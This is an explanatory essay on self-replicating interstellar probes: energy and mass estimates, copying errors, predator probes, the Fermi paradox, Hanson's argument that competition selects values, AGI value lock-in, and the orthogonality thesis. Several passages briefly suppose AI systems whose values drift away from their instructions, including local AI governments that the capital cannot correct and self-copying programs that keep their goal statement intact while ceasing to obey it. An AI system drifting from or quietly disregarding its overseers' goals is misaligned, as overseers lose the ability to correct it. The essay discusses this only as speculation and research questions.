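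A more gradual plan would start with industry that can't yet make everything it needs. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) suggests landing as little as 12 tons of equipment on the Moon over about 20 years. People would operate it remotely, and each round of locally made machines would be more capable and need fewer imports. By the end, the industry would weigh between 156 and 40,000 tons, run itself, and be ready to spread to the asteroid belt. These figures come from simple modelling.

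As of 2026, engineers can make some of the moving parts of a self-copying factory, but the electronics still depend on human supply chains. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) notes that mathematicians have proved that self-replicating machines can exist, but that building one has been harder. In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), the astronomer David Kipping still calls such machines a plausible extrapolation of human technology.

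Closure is easier for a machine civilisation that stays on Earth. The world economy already has it, since everything it uses comes from the Earth or from another part of the economy. The machines would have to replace the people, but they could keep the mines, the chip factories and the thousands of specialised suppliers. A probe would have to carry a version of all this small enough to launch.

### Six hours of sunlight

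The most ambitious calculation assumes that someone solves this problem. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimates how much energy it would take to send probes to every galaxy within reach. It uses "exploratory engineering", which means working out what known physics allows without claiming that anyone can build it yet.

The argument rests on two assumptions: people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, and they can automate any task that anyone can perform. Since bacteria, seeds and brains exist, the first assumption implies that people will eventually be able to build small self-copying machines and AI. The second implies that they can do so on a large scale, because machines that can build one factory can build a billion if they have enough time and energy.

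Armstrong and Sandberg distinguish the replicator, which does the copying, from the probe, which is the whole spacecraft. They base their upper limit for the replicator, 500 tons, on Freitas's 1980 design. His spacecraft would have weighed 10.7 million tons with its fuel and carried a 443-ton package that would land on a moon of a giant planet and grow into a factory. They think a real replicator could be far smaller because Freitas relied on such conservative technology.

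At the other extreme is a design for a molecular machine lighter than a bacterium, which nobody knows how to build. One proposal assumes a self-copying machine of 30 grams, including the AI and its manipulator arms. It cites the acorn, a solar-powered object that can weigh as little as a gram and grows into a large structure that makes more acorns. Data would take up little of the 30 grams, since researchers have already stored 6 × 10²⁰ bits per gram in DNA.

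The acorn is weak support for a 30-gram replicator. An acorn grows in soil that earlier life has prepared, with air and water around it, and only has to produce an oak tree. The replicator would have to start on bare rock and produce solar panels, computers and eventually a launcher for probes that travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that it would have lasers and a detailed knowledge of chemistry, but they do not show that these would make up for its harder task.

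**Stopping.** A fixed launcher near the Sun would bring each probe up to speed, so the probe would need fuel only to stop. The relativistic rocket equation gives the amount:

Δv = c × tanh[(I/c) × ln(m₀/m₁)]

Here Δv is the speed the probe has to lose, c is the speed of light, m₀ is the mass before braking and m₁ is the mass afterwards. I/c measures engine quality and is roughly the exhaust speed as a fraction of the speed of light. Rearranging gives m₀ = m₁ × exp[artanh(Δv/c) ÷ (I/c)].

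For a fission rocket, I/c is about 0.04. To stop from half the speed of light, the exponent is 0.549 ÷ 0.0397, or about 13.8, and e^13.8 is about a million. A 30-gram replicator therefore needs a spacecraft of about 31 tons. To stop from 99% of the speed of light, a spacecraft with the same engine would need a starting mass of 2.9 × 10²⁷ kilograms, more than Jupiter's. Faster probes need better fuel, so Armstrong and Sandberg pair each speed with a different engine.

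| Speed | Braking engine | Launch mass with a 30-gram replicator | Galaxies within reach | Time to collect the launch energy, 30-gram replicator | The same, 500-ton replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | Fission | 35 tons | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| 80% of light speed | Fusion | 15 tons | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| 99% of light speed | Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

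Probes could reach only a limited number of galaxies, because the universe is expanding and they can never catch up with the most distant ones. Some probes would also be lost on the way. At 99% of the speed of light, a dust grain weighing about a billionth of a gram would hit a probe with the energy of a grenade. The plan therefore sends forty probes to each galaxy at that speed, and two at the lower speeds.

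To collect solar energy, machines would take Mercury apart and turn half of it into thin mirrors and other collectors orbiting the Sun. The work would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. A third of the sunlight the panels catch would become usable power, and a tenth of that power would lift material into space. Turning this material into working collectors would take five years, and the new collectors would send their power back to Mercury to speed up the next round.

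These figures imply very rapid growth. A square kilometre near Mercury receives about nine gigawatts of sunlight. After the losses, that is enough to lift about 33 kilograms of material a second, which over five years would provide enough metal for roughly 670 square kilometres of mirrors. About six of these five-year rounds would produce enough mirrors to surround the Sun. The full calculation gives 31 years and 85 days, with most of the planet dismantled in the last four years.

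The fusion plan needs about 1.5 billion probes, which together take 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules to launch. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. If the collectors convert a third of this and the launcher wastes half of what it gets, 6.3 × 10²⁵ watts go into the probes. At that power, supplying the launch energy takes about 21,600 seconds, or six hours.

The rocket equation, the launch energies and the distances to the galaxies rest on well-tested physics, while the engines and the launcher are extrapolations from it. Armstrong and Sandberg are least comfortable with the fission engine, which has to extract 90% of the energy theoretically available from fission. If it extracted 50%, the same formula would give a spacecraft mass of about 3,500 tons instead of 31. The replicator, its AI and the automatic dismantling of a planet rest on the two opening assumptions, which include full closure.

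The result doesn't depend much on the replicator weighing 30 grams. If it weighed 500 tons, almost 17 million times more, the launch would still need less than 12,000 years of sunlight, a very short time compared with the age of the galaxy. Durability is a more serious problem. A probe bound for a distant galaxy would have to start an engine after coasting for billions of years. Error correction could protect its data only if something kept repairing them, and a packed 30-gram machine far from any star would have very little power for that.

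### How long the galaxy would take

The Milky Way alone is a much easier target. If the number of probes doubles with each round of copying, one probe becomes 2³⁸, or about 2.7 × 10¹¹, after 38 rounds, which is enough for all 2.5 × 10¹¹ stars. In Freitas's design, each generation takes about 1,000 years, because the landed package has to build a factory before the factory can start making probes, at a rate of one every 500 years. At 1,000 years per generation, 38 doublings take 38,000 years. His probe flies at 12% of the speed of light, so it would need more than 800,000 years to cross the galaxy, which is about 100,000 light years wide. Travel therefore takes at least twenty times as long as copying.

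The doubling calculation holds only if new probes can fly straight to stars that have none. If each probe went only to a neighbouring star five light years away, crossing the galaxy would take 20,000 successive stops. At 500 years of copying per stop, that would take ten million years, and the total time would depend mainly on copying rather than travel. Armstrong and Sandberg avoid this delay by sending probes directly to distant targets, so that two or three generations would reach nearly every star.

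Published estimates of the time needed to fill the galaxy vary for similar reasons. Centauri Dreams reports that in 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart put it at as little as 650,000 years. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) gives a range of 4 million to 300 million years for probes that copy themselves. Even the longest of these is a small fraction of the galaxy's age of about ten billion years. For faults, the number of successive copies matters more than the time taken, because each copy can pass its defects on to the next.

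### Copies of copies

A probe could keep a perfect digital blueprint and still produce worse and worse offspring. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, bases this argument on ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins. Ribosomes consist partly of proteins, so faulty ribosomes make faultier ribosomes. If their accuracy is below a threshold, the errors build up until the cell can no longer make proteins, a failure biologists call an error catastrophe. Above the threshold, the error rate settles at a steady level. In a probe, slightly inaccurate cutting and welding would produce slightly worse tools for the next generation.

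Kowald illustrates the danger with a simple model in which copying gets slower as a probe's working quality falls. He assumes that each copy loses 5% of its parent's quality, so quality after n generations is 0.95ⁿ, and that copying stops when quality reaches 10%. If stars are five light years apart and probes fly at 1% of the speed of light, the first 100 light years take 29,000 years and the next 100 take 114,000. The probes stop 225 light years from home, after 45 generations.

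Under this model, a civilisation that moved from star to neighbouring star would eventually stop spreading. To keep its quality above 10% through 20,000 successive copies, it could lose no more than about 0.01% each time. Direct flights would preserve quality much better. Even at Kowald's 5% loss per copy, three generations would leave 86% of the original quality. The 38 generations in the doubling example would leave 14%, just above the 10% at which copying stops.

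The model also assumes that every copy inherits all its parent's defects and adds new ones, which engineers would try to prevent. If only half of the parent's inaccuracy carried over and each round of manufacture added another 1%, the inaccuracy would level off at 2%, however many generations followed. Machinists have kept tools from passing on all their defects for centuries, or they could never have made tools more precise than the first crude lathes. A probe could check its parts against the stored blueprint, measuring them by the wavelength of light that a particular kind of atom emits, which is the same at every star.

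Kowald accepts that a sufficiently accurate probe would avoid the catastrophe, just as cells do, but claims that nobody would bother to build one. Extra precision makes the probe larger and slower to copy, and beings who live for a few thousand years at most would rather have quick results from nearby stars than slow ones from the far side of the galaxy. This argument assumes that the builders are mortal. A machine society that did not age would have much less reason to be impatient, and one that wanted to last for ever would have a good reason to accept larger, slower-copying probes for the sake of precision.

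The data need protection as well. Wiley repeats the physicist Frank Tipler's suggestion that engineers could make any probe with a corrupted blueprint fail to start. A simple checksum, a number calculated from the data that changes if the data do, might be enough. Wiley also compares the roughly 10¹¹ copies needed to fill the galaxy with the roughly 10¹⁶ cell divisions in a human lifetime. Many people never develop cancer, so he thinks the risk of a cancer-like runaway among probes should be about 100,000 times smaller than one person's risk of cancer. That estimate depends on copying a whole factory being as reliable as dividing a cell, which evolution has been refining for billions of years. Unlike a tumour, which dies with its host, a runaway probe could also go on copying itself.

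### Probes that eat other probes

A fault might change what a probe does without stopping it from working. A mutant that no longer recognised related probes could take them apart, since they would be a convenient source of refined metal and finished parts. Some scientists have suggested that such predators would keep the total number of probes low, which could explain why nobody has seen any.

Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, tested this on a simulated network of 500 stars, using equations that biologists developed for animals. If R is the number of ordinary probes at a star and P the number of predators, then, leaving out traffic between stars:

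dR/dt = bR(1 − R/K) − dRP

dP/dt = b′RP − d′P

The ordinary probes multiply at rate b until they approach K, the largest number the star can support, but predators destroy some of them. The predators multiply by consuming ordinary probes and die off without them. The populations usually settle, with the number of ordinary probes, R, at d′/b′. With Forgan's main settings, that is about 1,000 ordinary probes at a star that could support 20,000, a reduction of 95%. With 1,000 around every star, probes would still fill the galaxy.

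Forgan gave every star an endless supply of raw material and kept the stars in fixed positions, but he did not think relaxing either assumption would change the result. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, objected to a different assumption, that predatory probes would die out without prey, because such probes could still mine asteroids. When they let the predators do so, and made them multiply faster than they failed, the original probes died out and the mutant predators took over, growing in number about as fast as the originals would have.

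The two models agree on whether the galaxy fills up, but the difference between them matters greatly to a civilisation trying to preserve its founders' goals. In the model of Chen and colleagues, the machines that fill the galaxy are no longer the kind it sent. The researchers' design advice also puts the spread of machines ahead of preserving the original kind. They warn against a safety code that stops a probe from gathering materials once it no longer recognises its relatives. Linking the two functions makes it more likely that one mutation would disrupt both and produce predators that live only on the original probes, which would slow the spread. A civilisation that cared which machines did the spreading might accept that risk to stop mutants early.

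Neither model settles how often predators would appear or how far they could spread. Wiley argues that predators could not catch the leading probes, which fly outwards at top speed and stop only to make copies, because a predator starts behind them and has to stop to make copies too. This protects the leading probes only until they reach the edge of the galaxy, and it does not protect the settled region behind them.

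Preventing mutants altogether would be safer. For a 99% chance that none appears in 2.5 × 10¹¹ copies, the chance of a mutant per copy has to be below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. Error correction can make random changes to the blueprint this rare with little overhead. But it cannot stop a colony from deliberately rewriting its own blueprint, and once colonies differ, the ones that spread fastest may eventually outnumber the rest.

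### Why nobody has seen any alien probes

If probes could fill the galaxy this quickly, an older civilisation should have had plenty of time to do it. The question of why nobody sees any sign of one is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi. According to *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (2016), Hart seems to have been the first to publish the argument that, since aliens are not here, they do not exist. Tipler extended the argument to self-replicating machines and concluded that humans are probably the only intelligent species in the universe.

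Civilisations' refusal to build self-copying probes, on the grounds that they are too dangerous, could explain why we see none. But every civilisation, and every faction within it, would have to refuse for as long as it lasted, because a single exception would be enough to fill the galaxy. Another possible explanation is that nobody has looked very hard. NASA's Dawn spacecraft found no probe at Vesta or Ceres, the two largest bodies in the asteroid belt, but a small machine could sit unnoticed almost anywhere else in the solar system.

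Kipping extends the argument from the galaxy to the universe with a deliberately simple model. It has three parameters: how often a galaxy launches a wave of probes (λ), how fast the waves travel (u), and how long after the Big Bang the first could start. A wave never stops, and every galaxy it reaches permanently ceases to produce observers like us. Kipping calls such galaxies "infected". The infected share of the universe is f = 1 − e^(−X), where X is the average number of waves that would have reached a galaxy by now. If the universe were not expanding, X would be

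X = λT + (π/3)nλu³T⁴

where n is the number of galaxies in a given volume and T is the time since waves could first start. Speed counts three times over because each wave fills a sphere. Kipping's full calculation includes the expansion, which slows the waves' progress.

He uses the age of the Earth, 4.5 billion years, as a guide to how long a technological species takes to evolve. If waves could start that long after the Big Bang and travelled at a tenth of the speed of light, they would have spread through half the universe by now if just one galaxy in a million had ever launched one. A more cautious estimate adds 2.8 billion years for the first rocky planets to form, which raises the requirement to one galaxy in 240,000. With the earlier start and waves travelling close to the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion would be enough.

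Only a narrow range of launch rates would leave the universe partly filled with self-copying machines. Going from half full to 99.9% full takes only ten times as many launches. If the machines travel at a tenth of the speed of light, that is about one launch for every 10¹⁶ stars. If launches were even slightly more common, hardly any untouched galaxies would remain.

Kipping shows why our own existence is poor evidence that launches are rarer than this: observers can live only where no wave has arrived. Even in a universe that was 99.9% infected, everyone who looked around would find an empty neighbourhood. What we can infer from our existence depends on disputed rules. One of them, the self-indication assumption, favours possible universes with more observers. If civilisations and launches become more common together, the number of observers is proportional to λe^(−kλ), where k is a constant,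 and is highest when 63% of the universe is infected. Kipping offers this as a rough argument.

The model also provides little information about probes that leave inhabited worlds alone. A benevolent machine civilisation might explore quietly or use only lifeless systems. It would not count as an infection, and people could be living inside its territory.

The silence is therefore strongest as evidence against the combined claim that technological civilisations are common, that self-copying probes are easy to build, and that at least some of them would visibly transform everything they reach. It doesn't show which part is wrong. If nobody else has come close to building such probes, the sky would look the same whether they work or not. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that civilisations might instead be common but tend to destroy themselves before they can spread, in which case the silence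 would be a reason to worry about our own chances too.

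## The view that competition will decide which values spread

The galaxy could look empty because colonists have already passed through it. The economist Robin Hanson suggested this in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), comparing colonisation to a wildfire that takes the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. His explanation depends on the claim that colonists who spend resources on anything besides expansion fall behind those who don't, so the fastest expanders eventually hold the frontier, whatever the founders wanted. If he is right, a machine civilisation's founding values could become rare even if it copied them perfectly.

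### The race at the frontier

Some astronomers had used selection to reach the opposite conclusion. Carl Sagan and William Newman reasoned that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves soon after they invent apocalyptic weapons, leaving the peaceful ones to settle the galaxy. Hanson thought such arguments relied too much on astronomers' intuitions about society, and he built an economic model instead.

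In the model, colonists launch "seeds" towards "oases" such as stars, where each surviving seed grows into a colony that launches more seeds. Hanson assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, and that each colony is free to act on its own values. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so the first seed to land keeps it. Technology has stopped improving. The number of a colony's seeds that survive the next flight is then

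G = R / (C × A)

where R is what the colony has to spend, C is the cost of one seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive. R rises the longer the colony waits, and A rises with the length of the flight.

Suppose G is above 1 for some lineage at the frontier, so that the lineage multiplies as it spreads. It could give up some of that growth for speed, by launching a little sooner or flying a little further between stops, and overtake the other lineages, which would then no longer be at the frontier. Some lineage can always make this trade until G falls to 1. A frontier colony may therefore launch a million seeds, but on average only one founds another colony, and nearly all the colony's output goes into seeds that die on the way. *The Great Filter*, another of Hanson's papers, gives a shorter version of the argument, in which colonists who travel too slowly, linger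 too long or choose not to copy themselves end up outnumbered.

Toughness is extremely valuable because so many seeds die. If a seed faces the same risk of destruction in every light year it travels, halving that risk reduces the number of seeds needed to its square root. Where a trillion ordinary seeds would be needed, a million would be enough at half the risk, and a thousand at a quarter of it.

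Most of the settled galaxy would eventually lie far behind the frontier. Hanson expects the colonists there to keep their ancestors' preferences, so they would hurry to catch up with the frontier rather than build a lasting civilisation. The few who stayed would ignore anything that yields its benefits slowly, such as most starlight. He cites a survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars that found surrounding matter intercepts less than 1% of each star's light, which fits his prediction but fits an uninhabited galaxy just as well.

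Wei Dai commented on the paper and asked whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders and leave the interior almost untouched. Hanson replied in the mailing-list thread *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) that he doubted the interior would stay untouched for long, but that somebody would have to work out a model to see. His paper also allows for later, slower waves of colonists with very different preferences. If a second wave from the same origin travelled at 79% of the first wave's speed, it would reach about half the volume, because 0.79³ is about 0.49. It would find mostly slow-burning resources, but a civilisation that wanted to last for billions of years might prefer those.

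### What evolved minds would want

*On Evolved Values* (Hanson, 2021) extends the argument from what colonists do to what they want. People have a mess of poorly understood habits and desires, which evolution favoured because they led to descendants. Hanson thinks a mind that simply knew it wanted more descendants would choose better in varied and changing environments. He expects that, with enough further evolution, our successors, biological or artificial, will want exactly that. He calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows.

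Hanson thinks government doesn't remove selection pressure. If a world government decides who may reproduce, selection favours whoever is best at influencing that government. Generosity is also subject to selection, since someone who builds a useful bridge for everyone at the expense of their own long-run descendants makes people like themselves rarer. The only escape he sees is a strong civilisation-wide government that stops evolution or slows it drastically. He thinks this would work only until the civilisation met expanding aliens, and would risk gradual decay in the meantime, so he doesn't consider it worthwhile.

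He later added that evolution might have many stable outcomes, and that in some, maximising reproduction could also serve other values. For example, a machine society could allow its members to copy themselves only if they had treated people well. Considerate machines would then have the most descendants. Hanson doubts that anyone could maintain such conditions for long. His point about governments also applies, because selection would favour machines that impressed whoever granted the permission.

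Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) responds to the philosopher William MacAskill, whose book *What We Owe the Future* warned that whoever controls AGI might fix their values indefinitely. Hanson thinks the book confuses two processes. In the first, a single power with stable values could take over the world and forbid change. In the second, decentralised competition in a stable universe could make the fittest values the most common. He is sceptical of the takeover. He argues that immortality doesn't keep values stable, since firms, clubs, cities and nations are roughly immortal and their values often change greatly, and software, which doesn't age either, "consistently rots".

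Firms and software are weaker examples than they seem. Firms change partly because new people join them, and software changes because programmers edit it or replace the systems it depends on. Neither is reset every evening to a tested copy, as many of the AI workers in *AGI and Lock-in* would be. Hanson shows that immortality alone does not prevent change, which is why *AGI and Lock-in* also proposes resets and supervision.

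Hanson's warning about MacAskill's remedy for competition is harder to answer. MacAskill wants a central power strong enough to limit competition while people reflect on their values, perhaps for centuries. Hanson points out that such a power could also freeze values, and guesses that it would do so much sooner than competition would. A civilisation that wants to avoid being shaped by competition has to accept some of that risk.

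### Three ways to stop the competition

Hanson (2008) wrote in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the kind of colonists who settle space will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Guive Assadi examines what that coordination would have to look like in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* He defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad, and it can include competition that somebody set up for a purpose, such as elections or markets.

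Assadi's historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, so their populations grew and they tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and suffered more disease, so most people would probably have rejected the change if anyone could have offered them the choice.

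Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future:

- A world government could ban practices that bring a competitive advantage but lead somewhere nobody wants.
- Independent powers could coordinate closely enough to restrain themselves. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots and moved one spot along each day, and they enforced the system themselves.
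- Defence could become so much easier than attack that each local authority could ignore what its competitors did.

If an evolutionary future is inevitable unless at least one of these conditions holds, its probability is at least the chance that all three fail. Someone who gives each condition a 50% chance, assuming the previous ones have failed, should put that minimum at 0.5³, or 12.5%. To bring it below 1%, they would have to give each condition about a 79% chance. The real risk could be higher, because a condition can hold for a while and then lapse. Assadi notes that a world government that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time left to life on Earth.

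He also considers the objection that modern societies keep many practices that look competitively harmful, such as strict limits on nuclear power. These practices may last only while technology changes so fast that selection rarely has time to favour the institutions best suited to any one level of it. If progress stopped, selection would have that time. At the technological maturity that Finnveden and colleagues describe, new inventions could no longer upset a civilisation's values, but small differences between competitors would have millions of years to add up.

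Assadi doesn't think any of this is settled. He thinks AGI might let people choose their future for the first time, for much the same reasons that Finnveden and colleagues give. But two of his conditions, world government and close coordination, get harder to meet as a civilisation spreads out.

### Orders that take 100,000 years

An order sent from one edge of the galaxy to the other takes at least 100,000 years to arrive, and the reply takes just as long. A government at the centre would still wait 100,000 years to learn whether a colony at the edge had obeyed.

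Suppose a colony 1,000 light years from the capital rebels. The news takes 1,000 years to reach the capital, and ships flying at a tenth of the speed of light take another 10,000 years to reach the rebels. If the number of rebel colonies doubled every 1,000 years, it could grow from one to about 2,000 before the ships arrived.

A government could avoid this delay by putting loyal AI officials and forces in every colony. The dominant institution described earlier would then consist of many local governments with the same instructions. They could each respond to a rebellion at once, but the capital could not correct them if their own values changed. Central rule over the galaxy would therefore mostly mean writing the instructions and trusting every local government to follow them.

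Colonies might also become rivals without any of them rebelling. Assadi gives two reasons why rational parties can fail to make a bargain that would benefit them all. They may disagree about their relative strength because each has private information, and they may be unable to make one another keep promises. Both problems get worse with distance. A colony sees a neighbour 1,000 light years away as it was 1,000 years ago, so it would learn of a broken treaty 1,000 years late. If the neighbour launched a missile at 99% of the speed of light, the missile would arrive only about ten years after the light from its launch. A peaceful colony that could not verify its neighbour's intentions might decide to attack first.

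The Alanya fishers had none of these difficulties, because each could see who was in the wrong spot that morning. An agreement between settlements around different stars would have to work with far less policing.

But distance also makes conquest difficult. To stop from half the speed of light, a spacecraft with the fission engine discussed earlier must start braking with about a million times the mass it lands. The defenders can use the energy of their star and nearby asteroids. Destroying a colony is much easier than occupying it, because a missile doesn't have to stop, but an attacker that only destroys gains no working territory. Attacks may therefore threaten the colonies' survival more than they affect the distribution of values among the survivors.

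*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) is more hopeful, arguing that evolution may favour cooperation and that cooperation rises with wealth. Part of its evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Players refuse unfair offers less often when the sum is larger. This is weak evidence for peace between machine colonies, because the players are human and accepting an unfair share because it is still a lot of money is a limited kind of cooperation. The argument also ties cooperation to wealth, and Hanson's frontier colonists would have almost nothing to spare.

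### Karnofsky's weak point

Holden Karnofsky faced the problem of competition when he argued, in a series of essays, that this could be the most important century in history, partly because advanced AI might make societies stable for billions of years. Hanson criticised this on his blog, Overcoming Bias, and the two discussed it briefly in the comments. Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in "most important century"*, then listed lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case. He called his original discussion "pretty hand-wavy" and said that no in-depth technical report supported it, only informal notes by Riedel, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*.

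Like Finnveden and colleagues, Karnofsky thinks technology could remove most of what has unsettled past societies, but he accepts that it would not obviously prevent attacks from outside. A government with complete control over its own society could still have to change if a neighbour threatened it.

He gives three reasons why this might stop. Whoever first automated science might make the equivalent of several centuries of progress in a few months, and so have no serious rival on Earth. The major powers might foresee that danger and divide up the galaxy by treaty, perhaps an enforceable one. Or space settlements might be easier to defend than to attack. The third reason is the most important, because a lead on Earth would not by itself stop new rivals from appearing among the colonies, and distance would make a treaty harder to maintain, but strong defences would protect a settlement even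 if its neighbours had changed completely.

Karnofsky replied to Hanson, in part, that unrestrained competition could itself have a predictable result. He understood Hanson to expect the population to grow until nearly everyone had to work constantly to survive. If so, the most ambitious, hard-working and aggressive digital beings would come to populate most of the galaxy, and they might do little but strive for resources. This outcome could last as long as a dictatorship, even though no ruler would have chosen it.

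Karnofsky distinguishes this future from one in which governments lock in whatever they choose, and from "true dynamism", where events stay unpredictable, perhaps because someone deliberately acted to preserve diversity. He thinks this century could determine which of these futures we get. He adds that most of his wider argument holds even without lock-in, because the change from a world run by people to one run by something else would happen only once.

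### Patient colonists

Founders who care about more than expansion could tell their probes to expand as fast as possible and pursue other goals only once there was no more territory to win. At the frontier, such a probe would behave just like one whose only goal was territory. Selection there acts on speed and survival, so it would hardly favour one over the other.

Instructions about a probe's later goals would add very little weight. The probe already has to carry designs for a whole industrial economy, maps of the sky and an AI to run everything. The instructions might add a billionth to this data, and might slow the probe by as little as one part in a trillion, because the fuel, shielding and machinery weigh far more than the data. At that rate, it would fall a hundredth of a light year behind a rival that travelled ten billion light years. Chance events, such as a collision with dust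 or a slightly longer gap between stars, would matter much more.

If probes could travel any distance, even this tiny handicap would eventually be decisive. But the expansion of the universe limits how far they can get, so the race ends. As the end approaches, extra speed becomes less valuable, so patient colonists have less reason to burn resources for it. Until then, they would have to waste nearly as much as their rivals wherever that made them significantly faster.

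The plan has drawbacks beyond the weight of the instructions. The patient colonists need a large share of the frontier at the start, because keeping pace does not win back territory that others already hold. They also need to recognise when the race is over and then stop, which requires much foresight and self-control. Engineers can build self-control into a probe more easily than they can find it in a person, but the instruction has to survive while it does nothing useful. Whales lost their legs because legs no longer helped them, and Assadi suggests that digital minds could lose unused goals in the same way. Error correction would have to preserve those goals, because selection would not.

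Finally, the colonists have to hold the territory they have won. Once they turn from expansion to building good lives, a neighbour that never intended to stop expanding can devote its whole economy to taking that territory.

### What a 1% handicap does

Guarding values takes spare copies, inspections and time, so it may slow a lineage's growth more than patience alone would. Suppose a lineage that takes these precautions starts at the same size as a rival but leaves 1% fewer descendants in each generation. After n generations it is 0.99ⁿ times the rival's size, and its share of the total is 0.99ⁿ / (1 + 0.99ⁿ). After the 38 doublings that would provide a probe for every star in the galaxy, the careful lineage still makes up about 41% of the total. After about 458 generations it is only 1% of the rival's size.

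| Rounds of copying | Careful lineage's share with a 10% handicap | With a 1% handicap | With a 0.01% handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| 38 | 2% | 41% | 50% |
| 458 | practically 0 | 1% | 49% |
| 20,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 12% |

The number of generations depends on how far each probe can fly. *Space races* describes Hanson's model as one of short journeys and many generations, and contrasts it with long-range colonisation, where a few generations are enough and selection has little time to act. A lineage with a 1% handicap would be almost level with its rival after two or three generations of direct flights, but it would have practically disappeared after 20,000 stops if probes moved only from each star to the next.

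Hanson's seeds fall between these cases because he assumes each flies much further than the distance between neighbouring stars. If every flight covered 1,000 light years, crossing the galaxy would take 100 rounds and leave the careful lineage with about 27%. Although that is a serious loss, the founding values would still govern tens of billions of stars. Selection could remove those values within one galaxy only if the handicap were larger or the competition continued after the galaxy was full.

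Whether the competition continues once every star is taken depends on whether lineages can defend their territory. If each can hold its stars indefinitely, the shares stop changing at that point, and a 41% share can remain 41%. If stars can still be captured, every change of ownership is another round of competition. At 1,000 years per round, the careful lineage would fall to 1% of its rival's size in less than half a million years.

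The calculation also starts with a rival that is already as numerous as the careful lineage. If the rival began as a single mutant among a billion loyal colonies, with the same 1% advantage, it would need about 2,060 rounds to catch up. If no variant ever appeared, selection would have no effect. Error correction can make accidental variants extremely rare, as the previous section showed, but it cannot remove differences that exist from the start, such as when two countries with different values each launch a probe.

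### Evidence that would favour either side

The answer depends partly on engineering. A small replicator that could restart reliably after a very long flight would make direct colonisation possible and keep the number of rounds low, which would favour durable values. Hanson's case would be stronger if self-copying factories were so heavy, or so likely to fail in flight, that probes had to stop and rebuild every few light years.

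Experiments could measure variation directly. Researchers could let a large population of self-copying programs compete for computing power, give each one an error-checked statement of its goals, and reward faster copying. If the programs kept acting on those goals over thousands of generations, even when ignoring them would have let them copy faster, that would count against Hanson. Researchers would need to check the programs' behaviour as well as their files, since a program could keep its statement of goals intact and stop obeying it.

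Defence is harder to test, because wars on Earth involve neighbours who can see each other and supply their armies. The most useful evidence would be a good estimate of the resources needed to detect and stop an object travelling near the speed of light, compared with those needed to launch one. Reliable ways to verify a distant AI system's intentions would also help the patient colonists, because agreements could then replace some weapons.

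Astronomers might settle part of the argument by finding an alien civilisation. Hanson predicts activity concentrated at a moving frontier, with abandoned mines and launchers behind it and a shortage of any resource that supports fast growth. A region where a civilisation had used starlight steadily for a billion years would be strong evidence against him, since the colonists he describes would have left long before.

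## Whether a machine society would stay good to people

A machine civilisation could preserve its founding values for a billion years and still treat people badly, if concern for people was never among those values or was too weak to matter. Writers who expect machines to treat people well usually argue that greater intelligence might bring better morals, that the designers might build benevolence in, or that supporting people might take so few resources that the machines would have no motive to give them too little.

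### Intelligence and morals

Much human cruelty depends on factual mistakes and bad reasoning. Slave owners told themselves that the people they owned were unfit for freedom, and a clearer thinker with no financial stake in slavery would have seen that this was false. A superintelligence might see through every such excuse. Özkural (2014) argues in *Godseed* that more intelligent agents understand the world better, including ethics, and so form better goals. He also considers selfishness irrational, because species that work together achieve more than any individual can. The view is common enough that Yampolskiy (2021) lists "Superintelligence is Benevolence" in *AI Risk Skepticism* among the standard reasons people give for not worrying about AI.

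The main objection is the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, if a programmer reverses a chess program's scoring so that it tries to lose, the same skill at looking ahead makes it very good at losing.

The blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) stresses that intelligence here means skill at finding ways to reach a goal. Defining intelligence to include wisdom would make a cruel superintelligence a contradiction in terms, but it wouldn't make a machine that was brilliant at reaching its goals any less dangerous.

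*General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version of the thesis in three steps. It first argues that superintelligent agents with almost any goal can exist, both as mathematical ideals and as machines that physics allows. It then argues that if people can build human-level AI, they can give it an extremely wide range of goals. Finally, it extends this second claim to any superintelligence that people could build, directly or by building the machines that build it.

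All this concerns what is possible and is little guide to what is likely. Özkural complains that nobody has explored the full range of possible minds, so nobody knows how many of them are dangerous. Engineers also don't pick minds at random, but if machines turn out kind because engineers chose their goals well, the kindness comes from that choice and not from the machines' intelligence. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* uses examples of very intelligent people to suggest that their intelligence had little effect on their ethics, but this evidence is thin because even the cleverest humans share most of their biology with everyone else.

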